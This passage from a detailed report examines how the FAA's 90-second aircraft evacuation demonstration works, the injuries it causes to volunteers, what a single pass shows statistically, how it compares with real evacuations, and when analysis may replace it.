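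The working group wanted to go further and use only the age and sex groups least likely to be injured. The FAA decided to wait until research could identify a group that was safer but no faster than the existing one, and as of 2004 it had still not proposed such a mix. Fit young adults are the least likely to be injured, but they also leave the aircraft fastest. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that testing with them would give only optimistic estimates, and that the results might not be comparable with earlier demonstrations. The FAA has nevertheless accepted some loss of realism. Jeff Gardlin, an FAA specialist in cabin safety, told Runway Girl Network that the risk of injury is why the agency does not require young and elderly people to take part.

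Two other parts of the 1993 amendment made the demonstration harder, if anything. Pilots could no longer help in the cabin, and manufacturers could use ramps at overwing exits only on aircraft without their own means of descent from the wing. Participants must use overwing slides on aircraft that have them, which is more realistic but riskier than using a ramp.

### The 2004 amendment

In July 1995 the FAA proposed three further changes from the working group's report: a low level of light outside the aircraft, slides inflated before the start, and safety briefings for participants. It did not adopt them until November 2004. Of the ten parties that commented, four opposed at least part of the proposal. Some suspected that it was an indirect attempt to get rid of full-scale demonstrations. The FAA replied that the changes dealt only with how to conduct the demonstrations.

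#### Light outside the aircraft

The FAA acknowledged that helping the test director see accidents sooner would prevent only some of the later injuries, not the first ones. The light alone would therefore probably not have saved Myles.

The FAA had not tested this light level and relied on its comparisons of evacuations in daylight and darkness. One commenter cited a non-aviation study in which people moved faster in better light. The FAA answered that those people were finding their way along an unfamiliar route, whereas passengers in a demonstration are exposed to the outside light only after they have found the exit. It also rejected a suggestion to keep the hangar dark and give the test director night-vision goggles, because goggles cut off peripheral vision and the aircraft's emergency lights would distort the image.

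With brighter hangar lighting, the demonstration no longer tests whether people can see a slide by its own lights. In the older, darker tests, a poorly lit slide might have caused delays. The FAA therefore developed separate approval tests to show that each slide's own lighting is good enough in complete darkness. Whether new demonstrations are comparable with older ones depends partly on those tests.

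#### Slides inflated in advance

Besides preventing people from jumping too early, inflating the slides beforehand lets staff place safety mats correctly and inspect them. It also keeps the slides from hitting lights and other test equipment as they inflate.

This change reduces comparability more than the other two. In older demonstrations, the measured time included opening the door and inflating the slide. When slides are inflated in advance, the time for these steps can come from separate tests, so part of the final result may be calculated. Some commenters thought the lack of a fixed method for this would invalidate the demonstration. The FAA said no single method would suit every exit design, and that it would approve each manufacturer's method beforehand.

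Commenters also suspected that the real purpose was to save manufacturers from repeating demonstrations after a slide failed. The FAA conceded that there might be fewer repeats but said its aim was to prevent injuries. Manufacturers must prove the reliability of slides in other tests, and the demonstration already allows for failures by using only half of the exits. This is a reasonable defense of the standard, but the older demonstrations were still harder, because a slide could fail to inflate at one of the working exits and leave people with even fewer.

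Another objection was that the demonstration would lose the noise and distraction of inflating slides. The FAA pointed out that research tests with already inflated slides had produced evacuation rates consistent with those of full demonstrations. It added that manufacturers could play recorded sounds if evidence showed that the noise mattered. One commenter preferred doors that stay shut until the slide is ready. The FAA feared that such doors could delay a real evacuation, where people have no start signal and are less likely to reach the door too soon.

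#### Safety briefings

Manufacturers were already briefing participants on safety, but the briefings varied considerably from one manufacturer to another. A briefing limited to what the 2004 rule permits should not speed up the evacuation, so it makes results only slightly less comparable.

The FAA estimated that the new procedures would add $1,105 to the cost of a demonstration, nearly all of it for screens to hide the exits. It valued an average minor injury at $5,400 and a paralyzing one at just over $2 million. On these figures, preventing a single minor injury would more than pay for the changes.

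There is little evidence of how many injuries the changes have prevented. The A380 demonstration's injury rate of just under 4 percent was lower than the earlier averages, but Airbus had recruited half its volunteers from gyms.

### Whether the risk is justified

In the 2004 rule, the FAA called an injury rate of 4.5 percent "not an acceptable safety practice", but it continued to require demonstrations when it considered them appropriate. The argument for requiring them is that a few hundred people accept a small risk, usually of a minor injury, to protect everyone who later flies on the aircraft. A demonstration also shows how a crew manages a full cabin, information that the flight attendants' union feared losing.

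One argument against full-scale demonstrations is that a single trial yields little information for the harm it does. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that one trial gives neither a margin of error nor a level of confidence. Car manufacturers, by contrast, can repeat crash tests with dummies as often as they like. A more realistic evacuation would be more informative but also more dangerous. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) described this as a dilemma for all research on behavior in emergencies, because realism can expose people to physical and perhaps mental harm. Certification demonstrations leave out fire, smoke and panic to protect the participants, who still risk breaking bones on the slides.

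There are also objections to how manufacturers recruit and protect volunteers. In *Access-to-Egress II*, Corbett, McLean and Whinnery (2003) list the principles for CAMI's own evacuation experiments: informed consent, low risks weighed against the benefits, and fair selection of participants. A review board can reject an experiment or require changes to it. In a study with 2,544 volunteers, the researchers used a health questionnaire to exclude people with certain conditions and sent doubtful cases to a physician. Everyone had to step over a 16-inch barrier. A safety monitor sat near the exit with a bell to stop the trial. These volunteers faced less danger than those in a certification demonstration because they climbed through an overwing exit onto a padded platform.

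The Long Beach demonstrations compare poorly with these principles. The company recruited older people to fill a quota, and it ran a second demonstration after people had broken bones in the first. Most of the other participants worked for the company, and employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. The working group's draft circular later prohibited coercion and undue influence, but it left the manufacturer responsible for obtaining consent and did not call for an independent review board. Volunteers also have limited information when they consent, because some details are kept secret to protect the result.

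Whether the risk of injury is necessary depends on what other methods can establish. When the International Airline Passengers Association opposed replacing demonstrations with analysis, the working group replied that data from many earlier tests of similar equipment would probably give more confidence than one new demonstration. This argument is persuasive for a longer version of an aircraft that has already passed, with the same doors and slides, but much weaker for an aircraft like the A380, whose two full passenger decks had no close precedent.

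## What a passed demonstration shows about a real evacuation

The risk to volunteers is easier to justify if a pass shows something useful about the aircraft. A pass can be read as a benchmark for comparing aircraft under fixed conditions, or as a prediction that a full load of passengers would get out in about 90 seconds after a crash.

The FAA treats the 90-second standard as a benchmark. In 2020 it objected when the DOT Office of Inspector General listed the times of real evacuations in an audit of the rule, replying that the standard was "not relatable to an actual accident" unless all the same conditions existed. It argued that the important question in an accident is whether people can get out in the time they have. On this view, people can die even if the aircraft empties in 80 seconds, and everyone can survive a five-minute evacuation if there is no fire.

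The auditors answered that no other standard is meant to show how many passengers can safely evacuate an aircraft. Their answer is reasonable because the FAA uses the result to limit how many seats an airline may install, and such a limit makes little sense unless the test provides some information about accidents.

Passing the demonstration is probably only indirect evidence of how an aircraft would perform in a real evacuation. If aircraft that passed have a good record in real evacuations, a new aircraft that passes should do about as well, provided that whatever slows people down in the test also slows them down in accidents. This is plausible for narrow aisles and slow slides, but it is hard to check because few real evacuations have reliable times.

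The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, has argued that demonstrations are also useful because they expose weaknesses before an aircraft enters service. In a 1998 letter to the FAA, summarized in its *Emergency Evacuation of Commercial Airplanes* (2000), it noted that past demonstrations had revealed inadequate slides, which manufacturers then fixed, and had led to changes in the number and location of cabin crew. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a slide that causes trouble in a calm hangar will probably also cause trouble in an accident, while one that works there may still fail in a crash.

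### What one trial establishes

Even under the fixed conditions of Appendix J, a single pass is weak statistical evidence. Suppose an aircraft has a probability p of passing each time a manufacturer tests it with a new group of volunteers and crew. If the trials are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is pⁿ. The 95 percent lower bound on p is the value at which n passes in a row would have only a 5 percent chance of happening, which is 0.05^(1/n).

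| Passes in a row, with no failures | 95% lower bound on the chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One pass therefore rules out only an aircraft that would fail more than 95 times in 100. The aircraft that passed may be a good design that would pass almost every time, but one pass isn't enough to distinguish it from a design that would pass one time in five.

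The calculation leaves out how quickly people got out, but a pass in 78 seconds is better evidence than one in 89. The difference depends on how widely the times would vary if the manufacturer repeated the test. The A380's time was 78 seconds. If repeated times followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ seconds, the true average could be as high as 78 + 1.645σ at the same 95 percent level. The chance of finishing within 90 seconds could then be as low as Φ(12/σ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

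This lower bound is 99 percent if σ is 3 seconds, 77 percent if it is 5 seconds and 33 percent if it is 10 seconds. As σ grows further, the bound falls towards the 5 percent that comes from a pass alone. A single demonstration gives no estimate of σ, so an engineer has to estimate it from repeated tests of other aircraft and assume that the estimate applies. The A380's eight doors don't count as eight independent trials, because they shared the same crew and passengers, and the attendants were sending people from one door to another.

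The same uncertainty affects the benchmark. If σ is 5 seconds, the difference between one aircraft finishing in 78 seconds and another in 84 could easily be due to chance. The FAA's strict test conditions reduce the variation between demonstrations but can't remove the differences between groups of participants.

A pass that follows failures is even weaker evidence, because an aircraft with an even chance of passing on each attempt has a seven in eight chance of passing at least once in three. The FAA advises manufacturers to find and correct the causes of a failure before trying again. This partly reduces the problem, since the next test should then be of an improved aircraft or procedure. The MD-11 passed after two failures, but without using slides, so the three results are not directly comparable.

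Repetition is rare because the rule requires only one pass, and a manufacturer that has passed gains nothing by trying again and risks failing. Reaching the 95 percent bound for an aircraft with about 420 people on board would also take some 25,000 volunteers, cost between $59 million and $118 million at the FAA's estimated price, and injure more than 1,200 people at past rates. For comparison, the FAA could give its auditors reports on 43 demonstrations, covering all manufacturers and aircraft types from 1966 to 2017.

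Even 59 successful demonstrations would show only that the aircraft reliably passes the test. The evidence on whether this result carries over to accidents comes from real evacuations.

### The NTSB's study of 46 evacuations

Most research on evacuations before 2000 looked back at serious accidents. The NTSB instead investigated evacuations as they happened, including those after minor incidents. From September 1997 to January 1999, it recorded every evacuation reported to it in the United States in which people used emergency exits or equipment to leave an aircraft for their safety. There were 42, or about one every 11 days. US airlines made some 336,000 scheduled departures in an average 11-day period. The board added four later cases of special interest, for a total of 46.

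Few of these evacuations resembled the crash that Appendix J assumes. The most common cause was an actual or suspected engine fire, which led to 18 evacuations, 15 of them involving a real fire. Another eight followed warnings of smoke or fire in the cargo hold, all of which were false alarms. Only one of the 46 aircraft was a wide-body. Thirteen, carrying 200 passengers in total, were too small to need an evacuation demonstration. The board recommended extending the requirement to every newly certified commercial aircraft, but the 44-seat threshold remains.

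Of the 2,846 people on board, 92 percent were unhurt. All 11 deaths and 45 of the 51 serious injuries among survivors resulted from one accident in June 1999, when an American Airlines MD-82 overran the runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, and broke apart. Seats came loose and blocked the aisles, overhead bins fell and the floor buckled. Some passengers got out through gaps in the fuselage. The NTSB attributed two of the deaths to the evacuation stage, one from smoke and one from burns.

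Excluding the Little Rock accident, about 4 percent of the people in the study were injured, roughly the same share as in certification demonstrations. Six of the injuries were serious. One passenger broke an arm jumping off a wing, and five broke their ankles on the way to the ground. The comparison with demonstrations is rough because many of the aircraft were small and sat close to the ground, but it suggests that demonstrations fairly represent the injuries people suffer in a routine evacuation.

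Demonstrations are a poorer guide to how people behave in a real evacuation. The NTSB sent questionnaires to 1,043 passengers and got 457 back. Three-quarters of those who answered the question thought the other passengers had cooperated. But 29 percent had seen people pushing, 19 percent had been pushed themselves, and about one in ten had seen passengers in a dispute. Twelve percent had climbed over seats, most of them at Little Rock, where broken seats were in the way.

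More danger didn't necessarily make people less cooperative. Only 6 percent of the Little Rock respondents disagreed that passengers had cooperated, compared with 13 percent overall. But competition between passengers can still be deadly. After a Boeing 737 and a smaller aircraft collided on a runway at Los Angeles in 1991, 19 people on the 737 died from smoke inhalation, including ten who were in the queue for one overwing exit. The NTSB found that a passenger's delay in opening the exit and a scuffle between two passengers had each held people up by several seconds.

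### How long real evacuations take

Unlike demonstrations, accidents have no start signal. An investigator can time the evacuation from when the aircraft stops, from the order to evacuate or from when the first door opens, and the choice can greatly change the measured time.

The inspector general's staff reviewed 40 evacuations that the NTSB had investigated between 2008 and 2018. Only seven of the files contained an evacuation time or enough information to estimate one. The times ranged from 57 seconds to about five minutes. Five of the seven were accidents, and the audit gives these details:

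| Accident | People on board | Time (min:sec) | Problems the auditors listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Airlines 383 (2016) | 170 | 2:11 | Attendants could not reach the cockpit; engine still running; passengers took bags |
| British Airways 2276 (2015) | 170 | 2:32 | Cabin crew and pilots did not communicate; engine still running |
| Delta Air Lines 1086 (2015) | 132 | 5:00 | Poor communication and decisions; passengers took bags and used phones |
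| Dynamic International Airways 405 (2015) | 101 | 1:48 | Attendants did not hear the signal to evacuate; passengers tried to take bags |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | 155 | 3:00 | Inattention to the safety briefing; passengers tried to take bags |

The auditors estimated all of these times except the British Airways one themselves, using timelines in the NTSB's files. They did not say when timing started for any of the five. They put the evacuation of Flight 383, a Boeing 767 whose engine broke apart and caught fire during takeoff from Chicago, at 2 minutes 11 seconds. *Getting Out* (Werfelman 2018), a Flight Safety Foundation article, gives the NTSB's own figure as about 2 minutes 21 seconds, also without a starting point. The ten-second difference could come from different starting points or from different estimates of when the last person got out.

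The evacuations in all five accidents took longer than 90 seconds, although no flight carried more than 170 people. The aircraft might still have passed a demonstration, because an accident time may include time the crew spent deciding whether to evacuate, and people move more slowly when they see no immediate danger. The FAA told the auditors that the time people need is particularly hard to establish when there is no emergency.

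The table does show a delay that demonstrations hardly measure. In four of the five accidents, the pilots and cabin crew had trouble communicating with each other. In a demonstration, the loss of the cabin lights is the signal to leave, so no attendant has to reach the cockpit, wait for an engine to stop or decide whether staying on board is safer. A passed demonstration shows how fast a trained crew can empty the cabin once the evacuation has started, and in a real accident the time taken to decide to evacuate must be added to that.

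The difference was much larger for Japan Airlines flight 516. On January 2, 2024, the Airbus A350 hit a coast guard aircraft while landing at Tokyo's Haneda Airport and caught fire. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died, but all 379 people on the airliner escaped. The public address system failed, and the crew could use only three of the eight exits, one fewer than a demonstration would have allowed. The captain was the last to leave, about 18 minutes after touchdown. That time isn't comparable with the 90-second limit because it includes the landing roll, the crew's checks for safe exits and the captain's search of the cabin. Still, the fire left people far more time than the rule assumes, whereas at Los Angeles a few seconds' delay at one exit was dangerous. This supports the FAA's argument that survival depends on the time available.

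### The 2020 committee's review of about 290 evacuations

The committee that the FAA convened in 2019 studied the largest recent collection of cases, more than 290 evacuations over about ten years, with the latest in November 2019. It judged the level of safety very high and made 27 recommendations for improving it. In its 2022 report to Congress, the FAA agreed that the large majority of the evacuations had been successful.

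That conclusion is reassuring about outcomes but provides little information about evacuation times. Many of the events did not meet the legal definition of an accident, which requires a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, so they had no full investigation. The committee often had only brief accounts of them, and it found that nobody systematically collected data on such evacuations.

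The review is more useful for comparing the circumstances of real evacuations with those of the test. In about a quarter of the cases, the aircraft was tilted because part of its landing gear had collapsed or was missing, whereas in a demonstration it stands level. Other rules require slides to work on a tilted aircraft. The committee thought those rules adequate, but it found that manufacturers had no FAA guidance on how far the aircraft would tilt or how high the exits would then be, and were assuming different values. A more extreme case followed in February 2025, when a Delta Connection regional jet flipped over while landing in Toronto. All 80 people on board survived, although many had to release their seat belts while hanging upside down.

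About 16 percent of the evacuations involved Type III exits over the wing. People put the removed hatch in various places, including nearby seats and the wing, where it could block those behind them. Some passengers who climbed out didn't know how to get down from the wing, particularly if there was no slide. In March 2025, passengers escaping an engine fire on an American Airlines Boeing 737 at a Denver gate stood on the wing amid smoke. This difficulty may not appear in a demonstration if the manufacturer uses a ramp at the wing and staff are waiting below.

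In up to eight cases, at least one engine was still running. The committee also found that long checklists had delayed pilots in making the aircraft safe to leave. In another 18 cases, airlines had used the emergency equipment to get people off an aircraft when there was no urgent threat. Some airlines call this "rapid disembarkation". It is done at a modest pace and without the crew's full commands, so including it in an average of evacuation times would make evacuations in real emergencies look slower than they are.

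### What the demonstration leaves out

A demonstration leaves out smoke, children, people whose disabilities could slow the evacuation, and passengers who are already injured. The volunteers have no reason to fetch their belongings or film the evacuation on their phones. They know they are in a test, and most can assume they will not be seriously hurt.

The age and sex quotas don't cover body size. The auditors noted that the average American weighed over 30 pounds more in 2016 than in 1960. In 2004 the FAA found some evidence that girth could affect a person's ability to evacuate, but did not find that it meaningfully slowed people getting from their seat to the aisle. Its more recent seat-spacing trials used only able-bodied adults under 60, so they leave out the same groups as the demonstration does.

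The NTSB's questionnaires suggest that age may matter less than expected for injuries. About a third of the passengers who replied reported an injury, both above and below the median age of 43, as did 39 percent of those over 60. Older passengers were less likely, though, to think that their age or physical condition had helped them. Injuries were reported by 38 percent of women and 27 percent of men. All these answers were self-reported, and passengers who had been hurt may have been more willing to reply. The survey did not measure how quickly anyone moved, so it can't show whether older passengers held up the people behind them.

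The FAA answers such criticism by saying that a demonstration has to be safe and repeatable. Its officials told the auditors that smoke could injure volunteers, and that real evacuations vary in too many ways for any test to reproduce them reliably. The agency also argued that the audit gave the 90-second test too much weight. The FAA also relies on other rules, including standards for fire-resistant materials, stronger seats, emergency lighting and slides. Between them, these standards keep people well enough to move, give them more time to get out and help them leave faster.

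This is a good reason not to judge cabin safety by the demonstration alone, but a less convincing one for leaving the effects of passengers' behavior unmeasured. The auditors pointed out that the FAA had accepted that fetching bags and using phones could slow an evacuation. Separate rules may also miss the effects of combined hazards, as at Little Rock, where passengers faced smoke, injuries and a wrecked cabin at once.

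Researchers can study some of the missing factors outside certification. After a fire on a Boeing 737 at Manchester, England, killed 55 people in 1985, the British regulator commissioned experiments from Cranfield University. Volunteers evacuated a cabin, sometimes in an orderly way and sometimes in competition with each other. The results suggested that the passage through the bulkhead should be wider than 30 inches and that the seat rows at the overwing exits should be farther apart. Later experiments found that the number and performance of cabin crew significantly affected the evacuation rate and the passengers' behavior. A demonstration with a capable crew may therefore not represent an evacuation in which some attendants are hurt.

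### Carry-on bags

Appendix J requires bags to be placed on the floor as obstacles, but in a real evacuation passengers stop to take them from the overhead bins. In its 2000 study, the NTSB reported that retrieving bags interrupted the flow of people, and flight attendants said they had tried to take bags from passengers at the exits. The practice has continued. In 12 of the 40 investigations that the auditors reviewed, crew members said that passengers had left with their bags or tried to.

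It is unclear how much taking bags slows an evacuation. After the Chicago accident, the NTSB said it had found no evacuation in which delays over bags had caused injuries, though it called the practice a recurring safety concern. The FAA told Congress in 2022 that the committee's cases included no clear example of a measured delay, but it also said that many of the reports lacked details such as information about baggage. The lack of a measured delay is therefore weak evidence that taking bags is harmless.

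The effect probably depends on where and when someone stops to take a bag. Early in an evacuation, passengers are often standing in the aisle waiting for the exits to open and the line to move, and someone who takes down a bag then may delay nobody. If the same person stops once the line is moving, a gap opens and the exit goes unused. At the rates seen at the A380's doors M4 and M5, about seven to ten people could have left through a door during a five-second gap. A large bag can also block the doorway, damage a slide or hit someone at the bottom. An average delay per bag would not show these differences.

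In its report on the Chicago accident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA measure the effects of bags and find effective ways to reduce the risk. The FAA agreed, but by September 2020 it had not set up a research program. Its officials told the auditors that the problem was already known, that experiments could injure volunteers, and that research on educating passengers would be more useful. In 2022 the agency recommended that airlines tell passengers before both takeoff and landing to leave everything behind in an emergency. Some airlines already did so before departure.

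Education may well be the better use of money if the aim is to change what passengers do. But without measuring the delay that bags cause, nobody can say how much time a certification result should allow for it, or whether a new announcement has reduced it.

### Section 365 and the 2026 surveys

Congress returned to these omissions in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which became law on May 16, four months after the Haneda accident. Section 365 gave the FAA one year to study how to improve the evacuation standards for manufacturers and airlines. The study must examine past evacuations, assess the demonstration procedures and recommend how a test could safely account for passengers with disabilities, including wheelchair users. The FAA also has to consider children and older people, passengers of different sizes, people who don't speak English, carry-on bags, and the size and spacing of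 seats. Congress included the research on bags that the NTSB recommended in 2018. After the study, the FAA must set up another committee to propose changes.

The section does not order the FAA to change the 90-second limit or the conditions in Appendix J. The study was due in May 2025, but in 2026 the FAA was still arranging to collect some of the basic information the study needs.

One FAA survey concerns passengers with disabilities. The American Council of the Blind announced in *The FAA Survey for Passengers with Disabilities Regarding Aircraft Evacuations* (2026) that the survey was open for responses on April 1, and encouraged blind and low-vision passengers to take part. The survey covers a group that demonstrations largely exclude, and it can identify obstacles that a designer or trainer might overlook.

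The second survey is for people who have been through an evacuation or a rapid disembarkation. In a 2026 notice, the FAA said it intended to seek the required approval from the Office of Management and Budget to question passengers and cabin crew. The questions would cover injuries, the flow of people through the cabin, the experience of passengers with children or disabilities, and why people took their belongings. Investigators normally collect this information only if the event counts as an accident.

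CAMI is to carry out the work. According to FAA's *Passenger Evacuation Experience* (2026), the project has a budget of $82,329 and should run from September 2026 to August 2027. Its status in April 2026 was "proposed". The FAA traces the project to the 2020 committee's recommendations, not to section 365. FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Standards Aviation Rulemaking Committee* page still lists those recommendations as "Open". The agency had also promised its auditors a systematic process for collecting and analyzing evacuation data by the end of 2021.

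The survey should help explain why people take bags and where they become confused. It is less likely to produce reliable evacuation times, because few passengers will know when the evacuation began or when the last person got out. Past inquiries have also had low response rates. To compare real evacuations with demonstrations, the FAA would also need video or other timed records, measured from the same starting point in every event.

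## Deciding whether analysis can replace the demonstration

A manufacturer that wants to avoid a full-scale demonstration must convince the FAA that a combination of analysis and testing will give equivalent data. Section 25.803 does not define "equivalent". In a narrow sense, the data only have to predict correctly whether everyone would get out within 90 seconds. In a broader sense, they would also have to reveal the unexpected problems that a live test can expose, such as a slide that people hesitate to use or attendants who work badly together.

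In its 2012 circular, the FAA describes an analysis as a "conservative prediction" of what a demonstration would show, so uncertain assumptions should be chosen to lengthen the calculated evacuation time. The analysis predicts an evacuation under the conditions of Appendix J, not in an accident, so it leaves out the same things as a demonstration, including smoke and injured passengers.

The working group argued that many earlier tests can give more confidence than one new demonstration. This argument applies best to single parts, such as a type of door. Analysis is weaker at predicting how the parts of a new cabin work together, which is why the FAA wanted in 1966 to test whole aircraft.

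### From a 5 percent limit to no limit

The 1967 rule let a manufacturer use analysis only for an aircraft that had already passed a demonstration. The manufacturer could rearrange the cabin, change the number of seats by up to 5 percent, or both, if it showed by analysis that everyone could still get out in 90 seconds. Manufacturers used this allowance for small increases in seating and for shortened versions of an aircraft, where they generally relied on the demonstration of the larger one.

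On an aircraft with 440 seats, the 5 percent limit was 22 extra passengers. The limit was easy to apply but only loosely related to how hard an evacuation would be. Those passengers would barely lengthen any queue if they were spread along the cabin, but could add 20 seconds at a single door if they all sat next to it.

In the 1970s, the FAA proposed revising the rule to accept either analysis alone or analysis combined with tests. The rule that took effect in December 1978 dropped the 5 percent limit but did not allow analysis alone. The FAA thought there might not be enough data for a completely new model, or for one with major changes or far more passengers than its predecessor, so it kept the power to reject an analysis if it found the data unacceptable. From then on, the decision depended on the quality of the evidence and no longer on the size of the change. According to *Evacuation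 Demonstrations for Certification*, the FAA allowed an alternative to the demonstration because participants were being injured.

The FAA dropped the matching 5 percent limit for airlines in 1982. It reasoned that the manufacturer would already have shown that the aircraft complied, and that an airline's smaller test would cover its procedures and training.

The 1978 rule did not specify how much data was enough. The FAA discussed this at a public conference in Seattle in September 1985 and in working group meetings afterwards, but the participants could not agree on when analysis should replace a demonstration. The agency settled the matter itself in its guidance, and under the 2012 circular it will consider analysis for "all new and modified airplanes", because fewer demonstrations mean fewer people at risk on the slides.

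The FAA will consider a proposal to replace the demonstration with analysis, but may not accept it. The agency expects a demonstration if tests and analysis can't establish how a change affects the evacuation. The manufacturer has to identify the source of all its data and make those sources available to the FAA. The FAA advises discussing an analysis informally with its certification office as early as possible before submitting it.

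### Design changes that reopen the question

A manufacturer has to reassess its compliance after any design change that may affect an evacuation. The FAA lists examples of such changes and, separately, the kinds of tests that could support an analysis. The table pairs the main changes with the relevant tests.

| Design change | Tests that could support an analysis |
|---|---|
| Exits of a different type, number or location | How long the exit takes to open and its slide to be ready; how fast people leave through the new combination of exit and slide |
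| Slides not yet approved for the model | How long the slide takes to be ready; how fast people leave by it |
| More seats than the approved maximum, or more people at an exit pair than its rating | Whether the attendants' training and procedures get people out quickly, possibly with a full cabin leaving onto platforms or ramps |
| Partitions, galleys or other features that restrict access to an exit | How people move through the new passageways, especially where two aisles merge |
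| Attendants' seats in new positions | Whether the attendants can still manage the evacuation |

Changes to the emergency lighting may also need a test. On an aircraft with more than one occupied deck, the manufacturer may have to test communication and, if necessary, movement between the decks.

A manufacturer can easily measure a new slide's inflation time separately and use the figure in an existing calculation, because once inflation begins, the time it takes doesn't depend on the passengers or the darkness. How readily people jump onto the slide varies with the people and how well they can see it, so the FAA may want that tested with volunteers under the conditions of Appendix J.

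A manufacturer may need new evidence even if it adds no seats. If it moves seats from the front of the cabin to the back, more people may head for the rear doors than those doors are rated for. A new galley may keep an attendant from seeing which exits work or from directing people to a shorter queue, even if every passage stays wide enough. Moving an attendant's seat a few feet doesn't affect the doors or slides, but it may change what the attendant can see and how soon they reach the exit.

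If the manufacturer also wants its evidence to satisfy the rule for airlines, it must evaluate any change in what the attendants do. Training in any new crew procedure would probably become mandatory for every US airline that flies the aircraft.

### Close derivatives and new designs

Analysis is easiest to justify for a close derivative of an aircraft that has passed a demonstration. Many of the doors and slides are likely to be the same, and whole zones of the cabin may be unchanged, so the manufacturer can reuse the old results for those parts and concentrate on the differences. It can also use data from a door on another model, but then the FAA wants a strong case that the two doors are similar, including matching dimensions.

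Six of the ten most common airliners in the US fleet in 2017 had been certified by analysis. The DOT Office of Inspector General lists the tests and analyses behind each.

| Aircraft | Certified | Evidence behind the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A321 | 1995 | A320 demonstration (1987), partial test of the A321 (1993) |
| Airbus A319 | 1996 | A320 demonstration (1987) |
| Boeing 737-700 | 1997 | 737-300 demonstration (1984), 737-400 demonstration (1988) |
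| Boeing 737-800 | 1998 | The same two 737 demonstrations |
| Boeing 737-900 | 2001 | The same two 737 demonstrations |
| Airbus A320 with more seats | 2015 | A320 demonstration (1987), A319 analysis (2012), partial test of the A320 (2014) |

Two Boeing demonstrations in the 1980s supported three later models. Airbus relied on its A320 demonstration alone for the shorter A319 but added a partial test for the longer A321. The 2015 approval rested partly on an earlier analysis that had relied on the 1987 demonstration. Reusing data spares volunteers, but an error in one data set can affect several approvals. The auditors found errors in past analyses.

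An analysis can also support a capacity increase far larger than the 5 percent the 1967 rule would have allowed. The Boeing 777's capacity rose 25 percent, from 440 to 550, but Boeing also went from four pairs of exits to five, so the number of passengers per door stayed the same. If people leave through each door as fast as they did in the earlier demonstration, the larger aircraft should empty in about the same time.

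This argument assumes that the attendants can spread the passengers as evenly over five doors as over four. Data about a single door can't show that, so the FAA wants evidence that similar attendant duties, a similar cabin and a similar division of passengers among the exits have already worked in a successful demonstration or an equivalent test. It is strictest about passengers who walk past one working exit to use another. A manufacturer may assume this in its analysis only if people did it at an identical type of exit, in a full-scale demonstration of an aircraft with the same number of aisles.

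An aircraft without a close precedent can't meet such conditions using old records. The A380 was in this position in 2006, when the regulators insisted on a live demonstration. Under the 2012 circular, the maker of a similarly unusual aircraft could propose separate tests of its doors, its slides and the communication between its decks. The maker would still have to show that the crew could manage a full cabin, and the FAA suggests a full-scale evacuation onto platforms or ramps as one way to test this. McDonnell Douglas used such a test for the MD-11 in 1992. Certifying a new design by analysis may therefore still require several hundred volunteers and a complete crew, although the volunteers wouldn't have to use the slides.

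Once a new design has passed a demonstration, later changes to it may qualify for certification by analysis. Airbus used analysis to raise the seating capacity of the A380's upper deck after the aircraft had passed its demonstration.

Most projects are more novel than a slightly longer 737 but less novel than the first A380. The FAA has no numerical test of similarity for these projects, so the outcome depends on how its engineers judge the evidence.

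### How often manufacturers have used each method

The inspector general's staff counted the demonstrations and analyses that manufacturers completed from 1966 to 2017, using reports that the FAA supplied.

| Period | Demonstrations | Analyses | Share by analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1969 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 1970s | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 1980s | 13 | 6 | 32% |
| 1990s | 7 | 10 | 59% |
| 2000s | 5 | 3 | 38% |
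| 2010–2017 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

Manufacturers have moved towards analysis, though not steadily. They held more demonstrations in the 1980s than in any other decade, after the FAA had dropped the 5 percent limit. In the 2000s, demonstrations again outnumbered analyses. With so few cases, two or three projects can change a decade's percentage considerably.

The figures combine new aircraft with changes to existing ones, and manufacturers used 19 of the 29 analyses to raise a model's seating capacity, so the figures don't show that manufacturers have stopped demonstrating new types. A period with many enlarged versions and few new designs would produce more analyses even if the FAA had not changed its standards. The count may also be incomplete, because the FAA does not keep these reports and had to ask the manufacturers for most of them.

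The auditors worried that as manufacturers hold fewer demonstrations, analyses will depend on older and older data. Their count ends in 2017, but their report includes a 2018 approval, in which the FAA certified a model partly on data from a 1974 demonstration. One case is too few to show whether the trend has continued.

### The Boeing 747 exit dispute

The best-known conflict over analysis began in 1984, when Boeing proposed closing the pair of exits over the wing, one of five pairs on the main deck, on 747s already in service. The change would cut the maximum number of passengers from 550 to 440, so the aircraft would still have one pair of Type A exits for every 110 seats. The later enlargement of the 777 did the opposite, going from four pairs to five and from 440 passengers to 550. Boeing was already offering some versions of the 747 with only four pairs of main-deck exits. The FAA's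 regional office approved the proposal based on an analysis.

Without the overwing pair, some neighboring exits would be more than 60 feet apart, which no rule prohibited at the time. Flight attendants' unions protested both the decision and how the FAA had reached it, and asked Congress to intervene. At a House subcommittee hearing in June 1985, the head of the FAA, Donald Engen, announced that he disapproved of sealing the exits. He then appointed a task force to examine the issue and the related evacuation rules.

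In October 1987 the FAA proposed limits on the distance between exits and on the distance from any seat to the nearest exit. Under the proposal, Boeing could not have certified its new 747-400 with only eight exits, and foreign airlines could not have flown 747s with eight exits within the United States. The final rule of 1989 prohibited manufacturers and airlines from increasing the distance between exits beyond 60 feet.

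Boeing argued that the FAA had aimed the rule at the 747. The Lockheed L-1011, another wide-body airliner, also had exits more than 60 feet apart, and airlines were still flying it in 1993.

The calculation was not obviously wrong. As *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* explains, it gives the same time for 440 passengers with eight exits as for 550 with ten, because its figures for door opening and passenger flow don't change with the cabin layout. That result is realistic as long as there is a queue at the door. With 110 people using a door, the queue can last more than a minute. Someone who starts 15 feet farther away joins the queue a few seconds later, but the door stays busy and the last person leaves at about the same time.

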